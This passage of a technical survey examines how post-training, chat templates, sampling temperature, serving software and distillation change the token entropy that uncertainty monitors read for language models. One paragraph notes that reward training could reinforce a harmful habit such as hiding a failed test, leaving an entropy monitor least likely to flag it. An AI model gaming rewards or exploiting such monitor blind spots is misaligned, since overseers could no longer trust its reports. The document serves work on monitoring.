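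The remaining signal is too weak to screen confident answers on its own. To catch 95% of the wrong answers in this test, an entropy monitor would also have to flag 85% of the right ones for Mistral and 76% for Qwen. When Huang and colleagues rejected the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest was 77.7% for Mistral, up from 74.6%, and 79.3% for Qwen, up from 73.8%.

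*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found a similar contrast on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, ten samples from a post-trained model all had the same meaning. Any score based on how the meanings vary is identical for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions and 0.724 on 500 grade-school maths problems.

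Agreement between samples can also depend on how a question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that models may give very different answers to paraphrases of the same question, so ten identical answers to one wording are weak evidence that the model would give the same answer to other wordings.

### What each stage of training adds

An appendix to *The Alignment Paradox* follows Llama-3.1-8B through Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe. After SFT and DPO, the recipe applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a simple checker scores the answers. The table shows the entropy at the first token of the answer and the shares of all 22,267 questions that produced confident answers. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

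| Stage | First-token entropy (nats) | Right, score 0.95 or more | Wrong, score 0.95 or more | Errors among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so their length does not explain the trend. SFT lowered entropy by 0.81 nats, nearly as much as the two later stages together (0.88), even though SFT uses a proper loss. This is possibly because a proper loss calibrates a model to its training examples. If the people who wrote those examples knew the answers, SFT teaches the model to answer in their manner, even on subjects it has little information about.

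Liu measured a similar sequence in another set of models. Token entropy fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, while the share of questions on which all ten samples agreed rose from 0% to 1.5% and then 4.0%. The final share is far below the 40% in Liu's main test, so the loss of variety depends heavily on the model and its training recipe.

A second sequence in the appendix shows how writing style can distort these scores. When an older version of Mistral-7B went through SFT, its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 because it began to answer in full sentences, not because it became more cautious. Ordinary words such as "The" or "official" have many alternatives, which lowers the average token probability. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, SFT slightly increased the number of confident errors, from 1,341 to 1,473.

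Huang and colleagues trace the effect of DPO to the shape of its loss. For each pair of answers, the loss is

L = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Δ is how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β σ(−βΔ). It gets smaller as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so each further pass over the same pairs widens the gap. The argument covers only pairs in the training data, and it takes experiments to show what happens on other questions.

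In one such experiment, an already post-trained Mistral model went through ten passes of DPO on preference data. The first pass barely changed the number of confident errors on the factual questions, from 1,615 to 1,630, but heavy repetition made the model less accurate and more confident in its errors. Confident errors had reached 2,409 after eight passes, and accuracy had dropped from 47.8% to 42.9% by the tenth.

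### Certainty without information

Answers that aren't errors can lose entropy too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked models to pick answers at random with stated odds. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. The entropy of its answers was therefore zero, whereas following the instruction would have given 0.61 nats. When asked to describe the distribution instead, the model correctly gave 70% and 30%.

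They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training. The gap between the requested and actual odds, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Even the base model missed the requested odds, and each later stage widened the gap.

To confirm that the changed weights were responsible, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added varying fractions of the weight change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the gap rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it. Another version of Qwen2.5, which had instead received a large amount of extra training on text and code, showed no such increase, so the cause is something specific to instruction training.

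This matters for a monitor because entropy is supposed to be low when a model has a reason to prefer one answer. Here the instruction asked for variation, and the model could describe that variation, but its answers showed none.

### How much the chat template contributes

A deployed chat model receives its input in a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. This template could affect confidence separately from the weights. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, with and without the template. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it.

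So on these questions, the weights account for most of the miscalibration. Accuracy rose slightly at the same time, from 68% to 72% and then 73%. The larger model in each family was less miscalibrated, but the miscalibration did not disappear. With the template, ECE was 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.167 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The template made a bigger difference on the open questions in *The Alignment Paradox*. The table shows the number of confident errors in each condition.

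| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the weights, because the post-trained models still make 4 to 14 times as many as the base models when they receive no template. But the template accounts for more of the increase when it is measured by the number of errors rather than by ratios. Removing the template eliminates 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models saw two solved examples before each question, while the post-trained models without a template saw none.

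Both experiments imply that a threshold applies only to the model and prompt format it was set on. If a developer sets it using plain questions and then deploys the same model with a chat template, more errors will probably go undetected.

The template also marks whose text a model is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, with the answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence on the multiple-choice set was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on the form of the question. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

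That experiment measured the confidence a model expresses about a finished answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related effect in output entropy, which in post-trained models reflects whether they recognize the preceding text as their own. Given an open request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", these models settle on a topic before they write the first token, and disrupting that choice raises token entropy.

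An agent continually reads text it did not write, such as web pages and tool output. Its entropy could therefore change with the source of the text, even when the task is familiar and the agent is making no mistake.

### Low entropy as a trace of training data

Entropy can help identify which problems a post-trained model was trained on, even though it has so far looked like a poor guide to what the model has information about. Reward training lowers entropy more on the problems used in training than on others. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* uses this difference to check whether test questions have leaked into a model's training, which would inflate its test results.

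Entropy from a single answer did not reliably identify problems from training because it also collapsed on problems the model had never seen. The researchers therefore built a detector, Self-Critique, that compares two answers. The model first solves the problem, then is shown its solution and asked for a different one. The detector records the entropy at each token of both answers and measures how similar the two entropy sequences are, with a penalty if their lengths differ. On a problem from training, the model tends to repeat its reasoning, so the sequences are alike.

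To test the detector, the researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters on data that included some problems from two maths competitions and two kinds of logic puzzle. The detector separated those problems from similar ones left out of training with an average AUROC of 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other. Three methods based on the probability of the text averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, about as good as guessing. On a smaller model, the detector's AUROC was 0.60 or 0.61 for each of three reinforcement learning algorithms.

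The competition results are imprecise because each competition has only 30 problems. Still, the experiment shows that entropy after reward training can help indicate whether a model has seen a problem before. The task was also harder than most novelty detection because the seen and unseen problems were of the same kind. A monitor might do better on inputs that differ more from the training data, but the experiment did not test this.

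The useful signal is also harder to monitor, because it came from asking the model to change its approach and comparing two complete answers. A monitor that only measures entropy as the model writes would get the version of the signal that the researchers found unreliable.

### From wrong answers to novelty and harm

Most of the evidence on post-trained models concerns factual and mathematical errors. The evidence most relevant to novelty comes from PopQA, the larger of the two question sets in *The Alignment Paradox*. PopQA includes the number of monthly views of the Wikipedia page on each question's subject. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those with 10 to 10,000 views a month. Base models gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar subjects, while post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability above 0.95.

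These errors seem to reflect missing knowledge more than a close choice between two candidates. When the post-trained Mistral model was confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among all possible tokens. On TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects, the median rank was 6. A novelty monitor should detect missing knowledge, so it is a bad sign that entropy was low on these errors.

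But an obscure name in an ordinary trivia question is only mildly novel, because the form of the question, the language and the kind of answer are all familiar. A model might respond with much higher entropy to a strange instruction, a rare language or a broken tool, but we can't tell from the trivia results whether it does.

Entropy flags errors even less reliably in agents. In the web-browsing tasks of *ExpSeek*, entropy was often high mid-task simply because several routes were sensible. Post-training adds the opposite problem, because an agent may be nearly certain of one action even when several are reasonable, or when the one it picks is unreasonable.

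Detecting unsafe behaviour is a different task from detecting errors, and none of these experiments labelled answers as harmful or safe. If a scorer mistakenly rewards a harmful habit, such as hiding a failed test, reward training will tend to lower the model's entropy when it does this. An entropy monitor would then be least likely to flag the unsafe behaviour that training had reinforced most.

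## How do sampling temperature and serving software change what a monitor reads?

Training settings affect entropy by changing a model's weights. The settings of the server that runs the finished model can move a monitor's readings just as far while the weights stay the same. The most important of them is the sampling temperature, T. At each step the server divides the logits by T, applies the softmax, and draws a token from the result:

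pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and makes the output more predictable, while a temperature above 1 does the opposite. The effect on the monitor depends on which probabilities the software returns and whether the monitor's score uses one answer or several.

### How fast entropy rises with temperature

Let Z be the sum in the denominator, and let E[z] be the average logit under the tempered probabilities. Since ln pᵢ = zᵢ/T − ln Z, the entropy is

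H = ln Z − E[z]/T

The derivative is easier to find in terms of b = 1/T. The derivative of ln Z with respect to b is E[z], and the derivative of E[z] is Var(z), the variance of the logits under the same tempered probabilities. The two E[z] terms cancel, which leaves dH/db = −b Var(z). Because db/dT = −1/T², the result is

dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

The derivative of entropy with respect to temperature T is the variance of the logits under the sampling distribution, divided by T³. This is never negative, so raising the temperature never lowers entropy. At very high temperatures, entropy approaches the logarithm of the number of options. As T approaches zero, entropy falls to zero, unless several options tie for the highest probability, in which case it approaches the logarithm of the number of tied options.

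Between these limits, how fast entropy rises with temperature depends on the input. If the options that share the probability all have the same logit, the variance is zero and temperature has no effect. If a leading option competes with many weaker ones, the variance can be large, and entropy then rises steeply.

### When temperature reorders the inputs

Suppose input A has two tied options and no other plausible ones. Input B has one option with a logit of 3 and fifty with a logit of 0. The table gives the entropy for each input in nats.

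| Temperature | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 2.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 3.64 |

B scores almost five times as high as A at T = 1, but A scores about 28 times as high as B at T = 0.3. The order flips at about T = 0.49, where B's entropy rises by roughly 7 nats per unit of temperature. A monitor that reads tempered probabilities could therefore flag only B on one server and only A on another running the same model. Because the ranking changes, no single threshold on the T = 0.3 scores can flag B without also flagging A.

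With only two options, changing the temperature never changes how inputs rank by entropy. Entropy then depends only on the gap between the two logits divided by T, and it falls as that ratio grows, so the input with the smaller gap has the higher entropy at every temperature.

This guarantee holds for single tokens but can fail when a monitor averages entropy over an answer. Suppose one answer has a token split evenly between two options and a token that is certain, while another answer has two tokens, each with a logit gap of 1.5 between two options. The first answer averages 0.35 nats at any temperature. The second averages 0.48 nats at T = 1 but only 0.19 at T = 0.5, so the order reverses even though no token has more than two options.

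The tempered figure for B correctly shows that the output is predictable, since at T = 0.3 the server picks B's leading option 99.8% of the time. But the model gave that option a probability of only 29%, and a low temperature makes the system pick that option more often without making it more likely to be right. The untempered figure is therefore usually more relevant for detecting errors.

### Three ways temperature gets into a score

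The most direct is through the probabilities themselves, as in the table. Software that returns untempered values removes this effect completely.

Temperature also changes which text the server generates, and therefore which text the monitor scores. Each token's probabilities depend on the tokens before it, so an unusual early word can lead to a more uncertain continuation. Suppose a model starts with a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and the untempered entropy of the continuation averages 0.1 nats per token after the common word and 0.8 after the rare one. At T = 1, the expected average is 0.17 nats. At T = 0.5, the rare word appears only about 1% of the time and the expected average drops to 0.11 nats, even though the monitor reads untempered probabilities in both cases. Temperature may also change how often the sampled text is right, and therefore which errors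 the monitor has to find.

Moslonka and colleagues tested this with their learned version of average token entropy, using untempered probabilities. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 on a 10-billion-parameter Falcon model changed the AUROC by less than one point. This is reassuring for short factual answers, where sampling has few places to branch, but the test did not cover long reasoning and agent runs, which have many more. The scores could also shift up or down overall without changing the AUROC, so a threshold set on text sampled at T = 1 may still need adjusting at 0.6.

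Finally, temperature controls how much repeated answers differ, which semantic entropy measures. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer, "Paris" with probability 0.8 or "Lyon" with probability 0.2.

| Sampling temperature | Probability of "Paris" | Entropy of the answers (nats) | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 91% |

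At T = 0.3, the measured semantic entropy would therefore usually be zero, as if the model had no doubt at all.

Using untempered probabilities only partly fixes this. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes two ways to estimate semantic entropy. One counts the samples in each group of meanings, and the other adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to one. If both cities appear among the samples, the weighted version with untempered probabilities gives 0.50 nats at any sampling temperature. But an answer that never appears gets no weight, so if all ten samples are "Paris", both methods give zero.

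### What serving software returns

Most interfaces report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. The server can compute them from the model's raw logits or from the adjusted logits it samples from. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, by default returns raw values, computed before temperature, penalties or any other adjustment, so according to its guide they do not match the probabilities used in sampling. An operator can switch to "processed" values, which include temperature and the removal of unlikely tokens, or request raw or processed logits instead.

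The guide lists this as a change from the previous engine, V0, which the project has since retired. According to an earlier edition of the guide, vLLM returned only raw values, and support for processed ones was still in progress. The meaning of a logged probability therefore depends on the software version and one start-up setting. For input B at T = 0.3, the entropy is 3.39 nats from raw values and 0.02 from processed ones. A team that changes the setting, or moves its model to a server with a different default, can break a working threshold even if the model and prompts stay the same.

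Commercial interfaces further limit what a monitor can read. Moslonka and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface also returns values computed from raw logits, but for at most 20 tokens per position. When Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per token from four models, GPT-5.4 returned only one. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, used a version of Llama 3.1 through an interface that returned no probabilities, although anyone can download the model and read them directly.

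A developer can check whether an interface returns raw or processed log-probabilities by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the values for the first token. The server hasn't sampled anything before that token, so raw values should be identical apart from rounding. If the values are processed, the gaps between log-probabilities will scale with 1/T, so a gap of 2 at T = 1 becomes 4 at T = 0.5. Multiplying the gaps by T recovers the raw ones if the server has not also removed tokens.

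### Seeing only the top twenty

When an interface returns K tokens per position, the monitor misses the entropy of all the others. Let Q be the total probability of the missing tokens and M their number. Their contribution to entropy is largest when they share Q equally, so

missing entropy ≤ Q ln(M/Q)

With a vocabulary of 131,072 and 20 visible tokens, the hidden entropy is at most 0.002 nats when Q is 0.0001, which is negligible, but it can reach 0.74 nats when Q is 0.05. Typical positions are much closer to the first case. Moslonka and colleagues found that their detector's AUROC on trivia questions levelled off at about eight to ten visible tokens.

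The error is largest where the distribution is flattest, which is where a monitor should react most. For input B at T = 1, the top 20 tokens cover only 56% of the probability. Summing over those tokens gives an entropy of 1.51 nats instead of the true 3.39, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one gives 2.12. An input with 20 equally likely options has a lower true entropy, 3.00 nats, but the monitor ranks it above B because the top 20 tokens cover all of its probability. Such flat positions are rare in ordinary text. They may be more common on the strange inputs that a novelty monitor is meant to catch, but tests on trivia questions can't show whether they are.

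When a monitor sees only one candidate for each token, rescaling gives that candidate a probability of 1 and the position an entropy of 0, so entropy carries no information. Pawar and colleagues measured the effect of this limit on a score that adds average token entropy to the variation in confidence across ten answers. On finance and law questions, the score's AUROC was 0.62 with one candidate per token, 0.70 with two and 0.74 with five. On SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, it stayed at about 0.46 regardless of the number of candidates. The score can still work without entropy. On GPT-5.4, where only the variation in confidence remained, it reached 0.72 on the finance and law questions.

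### Top-k and top-p sampling

Many servers also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Processed log-probabilities reflect this removal and rescaling, while raw ones change only if the server samples different text as a result.

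Top-p sampling erases differences in entropy between positions where the model is confident. With p = 0.9, any token with at least 90% of the probability is the only one kept, so the processed entropy is zero. Suppose the leading token has probability 0.99 at one position and 0.91 at another, and a single alternative holds the rest. The raw entropies are 0.06 and 0.30 nats, but the processed entropies are both zero. In the reward-trained Qwen model that Park and colleagues examined, this cutoff would set the processed entropy to zero at 92% of positions.

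Changing the threshold can't separate tied scores. The loss is also a particular problem for post-trained models, because in tests by Huang and colleagues, entropy's advantage over sampling on confident answers depended on exact probabilities. A monitor on such a model needs raw values, or at least processed values from a server that doesn't truncate.

### The original protocol for semantic entropy

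Farquhar and colleagues judged correctness on a separate answer drawn at T = 0.1, which is close to the model's most likely answer, rather than on the ten answers that measure the spread. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) follows the method's public code and draws the ten answers at T = 1.

This arrangement separates the monitor's temperature from the temperature of the answer the user receives. A system can answer at T = 0.1 and still measure the spread at T = 1, as long as the budget covers the extra samples and the interface lets it choose the temperature. A developer who instead reuses answers already produced at a low temperature will get lower scores than the published tests suggest, and more ties at zero.

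*Generating with Confidence* (2023) uses detectors that estimate uncertainty by comparing repeated answers, without access to probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 made uncertainty harder to estimate because the answers differed less. The paper predicts that such methods will not work at all at very low temperatures.

### No temperature is best everywhere

Raising the temperature makes sampled answers more varied, but it doesn't always make uncertainty easier to detect. Cecere and colleagues tested semantic entropy at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, using five answers per question, and found no setting that was best across models or question sets. For Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on trivia questions and 0.3 on simple maths problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on the same trivia questions.

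Correctness was judged on a separate answer sampled at T = 0.1, as in the original protocol, so the temperature under test did not affect which answers counted as errors. The differences in AUROC must therefore come from changes in the order of the scores, including ties, and from some sampling noise.

A poor choice of temperature hurt detection moderately on average. Across several detectors, a temperature picked at random did 5.9% worse than the best one for each combination of model and questions. Using the single temperature that did best on other models and questions only reduced the shortfall to 5.3%. Drawing the five answers at five different temperatures, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0, reduced it to 3.8%. These figures probably overstate the losses slightly, because the researchers chose the best temperature using the test questions themselves, so some of its lead would be luck.

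Pawar and colleagues swept a wider range, from 0.3 to 1.2, with ten answers per question. Higher temperatures generally made it less common for all ten answers to share a meaning, but this brought no consistent gain in AUROC. Their best overall detectors were classifiers trained on both token probabilities and differences in meaning. The average AUROC of these classifiers moved in opposite directions on two sets of about 200 questions:

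| Question set | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |
| AmbigQA (several valid readings) | 0.700 | 0.461 |

On HotpotQA, the share of questions with ten matching answers fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, so the classifiers had more differences in meaning to use. This explanation doesn't fit AmbigQA, where the AUROC peaked at the temperature with the most matching answers, possibly because ambiguous questions have several good answers and a higher temperature adds variety unrelated to error. The exact peaks are uncertain because the samples are small, but a fall in AUROC from 0.70 to below chance is hard to attribute to noise.

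Changing the temperature can't help much when the model is firmly wrong. Even at the default setting (T = 1 for the text questions), all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of the cases where the model hallucinated, depending on the question set.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses the way entropy changes over a chain of reasoning, instead of its level, to predict whether the answer is right. The method samples five completions at each step and checks whether the entropy over them falls steadily from step to step. In a test on 300 problems per temperature, chains with a steady fall were right more often than the others at every setting. The gap in accuracy was 23.1 points at T = 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The gap was largest at the lowest temperature, which does not fit the paper's explanation that the method is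 weaker at low temperature because uncertainty is understated and at high temperature because of added noise. With about 90 chains in the smaller group, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the four settings may not differ.

### More confident errors at a lower temperature

Simhi and colleagues studied hallucinations on questions that a model answers correctly when asked plainly but gets wrong under slightly different prompts. They counted such an error as confident when the model's certainty exceeded a cut-off chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones. When they used semantic entropy at T = 1 to measure certainty, 11% to 31% of these errors counted as confident, depending on the question set and whether the Mistral model was base or post-trained.

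Repeating the measurement at T = 0.5 produced even more confident errors, which Simhi and colleagues present as evidence that the phenomenon isn't limited to one temperature. A monitor can therefore miss errors at T = 0.5 that it would have flagged at T = 1. The increase alone doesn't show that errors became harder to separate from correct answers by ranking, because a lower temperature also reduces the semantic entropy of correct answers. Lowering the alarm threshold might catch many of the missed errors, but not those on which all ten samples now agree.

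### Where variation is useful

Some of the variation that temperature adds carries no information about errors. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, sampled answers at T = 0.8 but reduced the randomness of tokens that seemed unlikely to carry the answer, such as the opening words of "The capital of Brazil is". They also reused earlier tokens when the model was confident in them, mainly to save computation. Averaged over seven detectors, AUROC fell by at most 0.5 points in any of the eight combinations of two models and four question sets. Individual detectors were less stable, and one lost five points on SQuAD. Overall, the detectors needed variation in the part of the answer that could be wrong and lost little when the phrasing became more uniform, but a single temperature for every token affects both.

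For models that reason before they answer, most of the useful variation is in the reasoning. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier whose probability for the final label was usually close to 0 or 1, because the written reasoning had already determined the label. Sampling the whole response several times and averaging the results moved some of these extreme probabilities towards the middle. Temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best. At temperatures up to 1, adding more samples always helped, but with diminishing gains.

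A developer can also choose the temperature by fitting it to labelled examples, which is called temperature scaling. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues) found that a single fitted temperature made semantic confidence better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the usual fixed settings did.

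## What do distillation and label smoothing do to a model's entropy?

Many deployed models are made by distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a larger or slower teacher model. A student can match its teacher's accuracy and still have very different entropy, because its entropy depends on which of the teacher's outputs it imitates and on the training temperature. Label smoothing, a common change to the training targets, raises entropy on purpose.

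### Copying the teacher's probabilities

In one form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each input. Training minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −Σᵢ p_T(i) ln p_S(i)

where p_T is the teacher's distribution and p_S the student's. This equals the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two distributions, so it is lowest when they match. A perfect student then has the teacher's entropy on every training input.

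Confident teachers give nearly all the probability to one option, which leaves the student little to learn about the others. Developers therefore often soften the probabilities by dividing the logits by a distillation temperature, τ, greater than 1. If they divide both models' logits by τ, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, do for text classifiers, the two softened distributions match when

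z_S/τ = z_T/τ + constant

Multiplying by τ shows that the student's logits equal the teacher's up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The student therefore has the same entropy as the teacher, whatever the value of τ.

If distillation divides only the teacher's logits by the temperature τ, the student's logits have to equal z_T/τ to match the teacher's softened distribution. For example, if the teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, its entropy is 0.44 nats. At τ = 4, the student's logits are 1, 0.5 and 0, and its entropy is 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. A monitor on this student gets the same readings as it would from the teacher at a sampling temperature of 4. Adjusting the monitor's threshold may not be enough to correct for this, because changing the temperature can also change how inputs rank by entropy when they have more than two options.

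### Distilling an agent's policy

The temperature used to distill reinforcement learning agents can be far below 1. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) used deep Q-networks (DQNs) as teachers for Atari games. A DQN estimates the value of each action and normally takes the best one, so it has no action probabilities for a student to copy. The researchers created these probabilities by dividing the teacher's values by a temperature τ and applying the softmax. They left the student's logits unscaled. Because different actions often have nearly equal values in these games, the researchers expected to need sharper targets, and τ = 0.01 worked best. On the four games they used to compare methods, the students scored 95% to 155% of their teachers' scores.

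The ideal student's policy is therefore softmax(Q/0.01), the same formula as for the best policy under an entropy bonus with α = 0.01. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.95, the student takes the better one 99.3% of the time and has an entropy of 0.04 nats. At τ = 1, its entropy would be 0.69 nats. An entropy monitor on this student measures the gaps between action values, scaled by a temperature that the developers chose to get good game scores.

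Later work differs on which logits to divide by the temperature τ. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) divides only the teacher's, while *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides both the teacher's and the student's. At τ = 0.01, a student that perfectly matched the same teacher would have logits 100 times larger under the first method than under the second. A monitor that applied the softmax to each student's logits could therefore measure near-zero entropy for the first student and near-maximum entropy for the second, even though both rank the actions identically.

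### Learning from sampled text

A language model has too many possible answers to list all their probabilities, so developers often have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict that text.

Training on sampled answers can narrow the student's distribution because of how developers collect the samples and how long they train on them, not because of sampling itself. If the teacher generates the samples at a temperature of 1, the average loss over its possible answers is the same cross-entropy as before, so the student that minimizes it still matches the teacher's distribution.

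Suppose a teacher answers a certain kind of question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. To train a student, a developer collects one answer to each of 1,000 such questions and gets about 600 As and 400 Bs. If the student can't tell the questions apart, its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6, so it learns the teacher's split. But a student with enough capacity can memorize which answer goes with which question. Its training loss then falls from 0.67 to zero, and so does its entropy on each question. Repeated passes over the same answers encourage this, because every pass rewards more confidence in the one answer the student has seen for each question.

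The way the developer selects answers can narrow the student even without memorization. The table gives the ideal result for the 60/40 teacher.

| What the student learns from | Probability of A | Student's entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at T = 1, many similar questions | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Samples at T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Samples at T = 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| The better of two samples, if a filter prefers A | 0.84 | 0.44 |
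| Only the teacher's most likely answer | 1.00 | 0 |
| One memorized sample per question | 0 or 1 | 0 |

If A is correct and the filter detects this, the student's lower entropy on these questions is justified. If the filter selects A only for its style, the student becomes more confident without a better reason to be.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

A small student may be unable to reproduce the teacher's distribution. Its entropy then depends on whether training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(p_T‖p_S), which favours spreading probability over all the teacher's likely answers, or the reverse, KL(p_S‖p_T), which allows the student to concentrate it on a few.

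Suppose a teacher gives two answers 49% each and splits the other 2% evenly among eight more. Its entropy is 0.82 nats. The student is so limited that it can only spread its probability evenly over all ten answers or put 99% on one of the teacher's top two.

| Student | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 2.30 | 1.48 | 2.63 |
| 99% on one good answer | 0.08 | 2.66 | 0.68 |

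Minimizing the forward divergence selects the student that spreads its probability evenly, while minimizing the reverse divergence selects the concentrated one, so one teacher can produce a student with nearly three times the teacher's entropy or a tenth of it. Training on text sampled from the teacher minimizes an estimate of the forward divergence, which favours students that are too broad. If a student trained this way is too narrow, the cause is more likely to be sample selection or memorization than the divergence.

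### Variation within one student and between students

If two students memorize answers sampled separately from the 60/40 teacher, they will disagree on about 48% of the questions, although each puts all its probability on its own answer. Training a second student would therefore reveal uncertainty that a monitor on one student cannot detect.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) reports this pattern in language models. Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into ten copies of the even smaller DistilGPT2, using one sampled answer to each biomedical question. They then drew 1,000 responses per model and converted them into numerical representations of meaning to compare their spread. The students' responses were noticeably less varied than the teacher's, but the students still differed from one another.

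They also prove that a student's expected entropy cannot exceed the teacher's if the average of many students' distributions has no more entropy than the teacher's distribution. This follows directly because the entropy of an average of distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the condition holds. Cui and Pei tested the condition using variation in meaning as a stand-in for entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

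Their other experiments make the narrowing less certain. When 20 students learned from one shared set of teacher answers, each student's responses were slightly more varied than the teacher's. Cui and Pei explain that the theorem does not apply there because the teacher's answers were fixed. But each student trains on one fixed set of answers in both experiments, so this does not fully explain the opposite results.

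A third comparison is more informative for a monitor because it measures whether a student's responses vary on the same prompts as the teacher's. For each prompt, Cui and Pei drew ten responses from each model and measured the average distance in meaning between them. They then calculated R², the share of the variance across prompts in the student's average distance that the teacher's average distance accounts for.

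| Training | R² with teacher | Average variation | Variance between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, no teacher | 0.151 | 0.505 | not given |
| One teacher response | 0.071 | 0.678 | 0.015 |
| Five responses, all used as targets | 0.138 | 0.657 | 0.017 |
| Five responses, averaged | 0.144 | 0.641 | 0.017 |
| Five responses, weighted by variance | 0.152 | 0.644 | 0.017 |

The last method combines estimates from the teacher and the student, giving more weight to whichever varies less. With a single response, the teacher's variation explained only 7% of the prompt-to-prompt differences in the student's variation, so prompts that would trigger a monitor on the teacher would often not trigger one on the student, and vice versa. Five responses roughly doubled that figure, but only to the level of a student trained on reference answers without a teacher.

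Training on more teacher responses did not make the students agree more. Cui and Pei prove that in linear regression, averaging k noisy responses divides the variance between students by k, but in the language models the variance rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.017. The students' starting weights may matter more than the noise in the teacher's responses, since small random changes to those weights were enough to make the students diverge.

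These are weak models by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Cui and Pei also trained small classifiers only on the teacher's top choice for each input. On a forest-type prediction task, average entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.41 nats for logistic regression and from 0.46 to 0.22 for a neural network.

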